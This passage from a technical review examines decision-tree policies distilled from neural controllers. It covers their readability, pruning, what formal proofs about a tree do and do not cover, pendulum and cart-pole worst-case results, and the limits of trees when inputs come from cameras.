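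The claim that large tree policies are readable has little direct evidence behind it. Ringer and Tokic write that human-subject studies have consistently found trees easier to interpret than neural policies, but the two works they cite are a position paper on classifiers and an essay on what interpretability means, and neither is an experiment with controllers. They also note that a large tree with meaningful variables may be easier to read than a small one with obscure ones, and they call for user studies to test whether leaf count matches what people can understand.

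Small trees provide better examples. Marton and colleagues trained a SYMPOL tree to cross a grid containing lava, with the goal always in the same corner. The tree reached the goal every time, but the conditions at its nodes showed that it had learned only to follow the wall and avoid lava. It got stuck when the researchers moved the goal and the lava. Networks failed in the same way, but the researchers could not have seen this from the weights. A new tree trained with random positions solved the task. Bastani and colleagues repaired their 31-node Pong tree by hand after a verifier found a starting state from which it lost. In both cases, however, the people reading the tree were the researchers who had built the system.

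Pruning can make a large tree easier to read, but the return does not fall steadily as the tree shrinks. Ringer and Tokic remove the branches that the controller uses least, test the smaller tree, and restore the branches if the return has dropped too far. In the LunarLander test with continuous thrust, the return was 237 with 1,024 leaves, 138 with 116 leaves and 206 with 32. The standard deviations were between 91 and 164, so some of these differences may be noise. Pruning a safety-critical controller requires care because rarely used branches may contain the responses to emergencies. A test of average return can miss their loss if no emergency occurs during the test.

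### What a proof about a distilled tree covers

A proof about a distilled tree does not apply to the network the tree imitates, even if the two rarely disagree. If they choose the same action in 99.9% of the states they encounter, and disagreements occur independently, about 18% of 200-step runs will contain at least one disagreement. A single different action can change the outcome. The Pong and Turtlebot tests both found failures that a teacher and its imitator did not share. An engineer who wants to rely on the proof must install the tree itself and accept any loss of reward.

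The proof for the tree would also hold for the network if someone could show that the two agree on every relevant state. Unless the tree was made by exact conversion, showing this requires verifying the network, which using a tree was meant to avoid.

Exact verification can show that a tree has a small robustness radius, since neither VIPER nor SYMPOL rewards a large one during training. If a tree pushes left only when ω is between 0.04 and 0.06, its radius inside that range is at most 0.01. The exact algorithm computes this as quickly as it would compute a radius of 2. As a tree grows, its leaves usually become narrower, so there are more places where a small error can change the action.

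### Bad trajectories in simple controllers

Simpler controllers may also have more failures that don't show up in average returns. Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023), in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, compared a deep network with a network of ten hidden units and with short formulas. They did not test decision trees, but they built most of the simple controllers in a similar way to tree policies, by fitting them to the deep network's actions. They then tuned the formulas to increase reward.

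The task was to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there. All the controllers did about equally well in the training simulator. Cyranka and colleagues then changed the simulator's numerical method to explicit Euler, which is used to convert the ARCH benchmarks to discrete time. The table gives the average returns with the same time step of 0.05 seconds.

| Controller | Training simulator | Explicit Euler |
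|---|---|---|
| Deep network | −149 | −138 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | −157 | −304 |
| Formula fitted to the deep network | −165 | −659 |
| Formula from an earlier paper | −150 | −703 |

Explicit Euler adds energy to a swinging pendulum, which makes the simulation less faithful, so the drop in average score probably exaggerates the danger on a real pendulum. With the original numerical method and half the time step, which should be more accurate, the last formula scored −318 and the deep network −298.

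Cyranka and colleagues also found stronger evidence by searching for starting states with very low returns, then using interval arithmetic to prove that some of the resulting motions repeat forever without the pendulum settling upright. For the formula from the earlier paper, such motions exist even with the original numerical method and time steps as small as 0.001 seconds. For one of their own formulas, such motions exist in the training simulator. The search found no stable repeating motions like these for the deep network on this task.

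The worst return reported for a formula is −9,869.6 over 1,000 steps. This equals 1,000 × −π², the score of a pendulum that hangs motionless throughout. The printed formulas apply no force when the pendulum hangs straight down at rest, so this result may come from a single start in that state. With half the time step, the worst returns found were −1,996 for the formula, −1,578 for the small network and −819 for the deep one.

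The ranking was less consistent on a second task, swinging up a pole on a cart. In the training simulator, the formula's worst trajectory was by far the worst, and the deep network's was the least bad. With the other numerical method, the small network's worst trajectory was much worse than the formula's. When the researchers also halved the time step, the deep network's was worse than the formula's too. So simpler policies did not always have a worse worst case, and the deep network also had bad trajectories.

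Cyranka and colleagues state that their proof method also works for decision trees, so someone could repeat their study with trees. König and colleagues' cart-pole tests show that a tree can have a high return and still fail in rare cases. But they did not test the networks from which they distilled the trees, so their results do not show whether the trees failed more often than the networks.

### Cameras and physical machines

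The trees in these experiments take as input a short list of meaningful numbers, such as an angle or the contents of a grid square. A camera image of 84 × 84 pixels has 7,056 inputs, and a test on one pixel gives little information about where an object is. If the object moves slightly, it may cover different pixels, so the tree would need separate branches for each position.

On a robot with a camera, a neural network would usually turn the image into the numbers the tree takes as input, such as an angle. The tree's certificate doesn't cover that network. Suppose the tree's action stays the same for angle errors of up to 0.03 radians. This is useful only if the network's error stays below 0.03, and proving that for every possible image is harder than most verification problems on small control networks. An error limit measured on test images, such as one that holds for 99.7% of them, gives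 a statistical guarantee at best, and it may fail in fog or at night if the test images include neither.

Bastani and colleagues consider the restriction to symbolic inputs reasonable for safety-critical systems, partly because most proofs need a model of the system in those variables anyway. This argument works well for machines that measure their state directly, for example with an angle sensor on a joint. For a camera-based system, using a tree moves the hardest part of the proof from the controller to the perception network. A tree can still help, because engineers can use its exact robustness radius to work out how accurate the perception network has to be at each state.

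All the returns in this comparison come from simulators, and Ringer and Tokic leave the use of their pruned trees in critical environments to future work. A physical machine adds delays and friction, and its sampling rate may differ from the simulator's time step. Before relying on a tree's simulated score, an engineer should at least repeat the tests with several time steps and realistic delays, because a controller that switches between fixed forces can swing further if each switch comes late.
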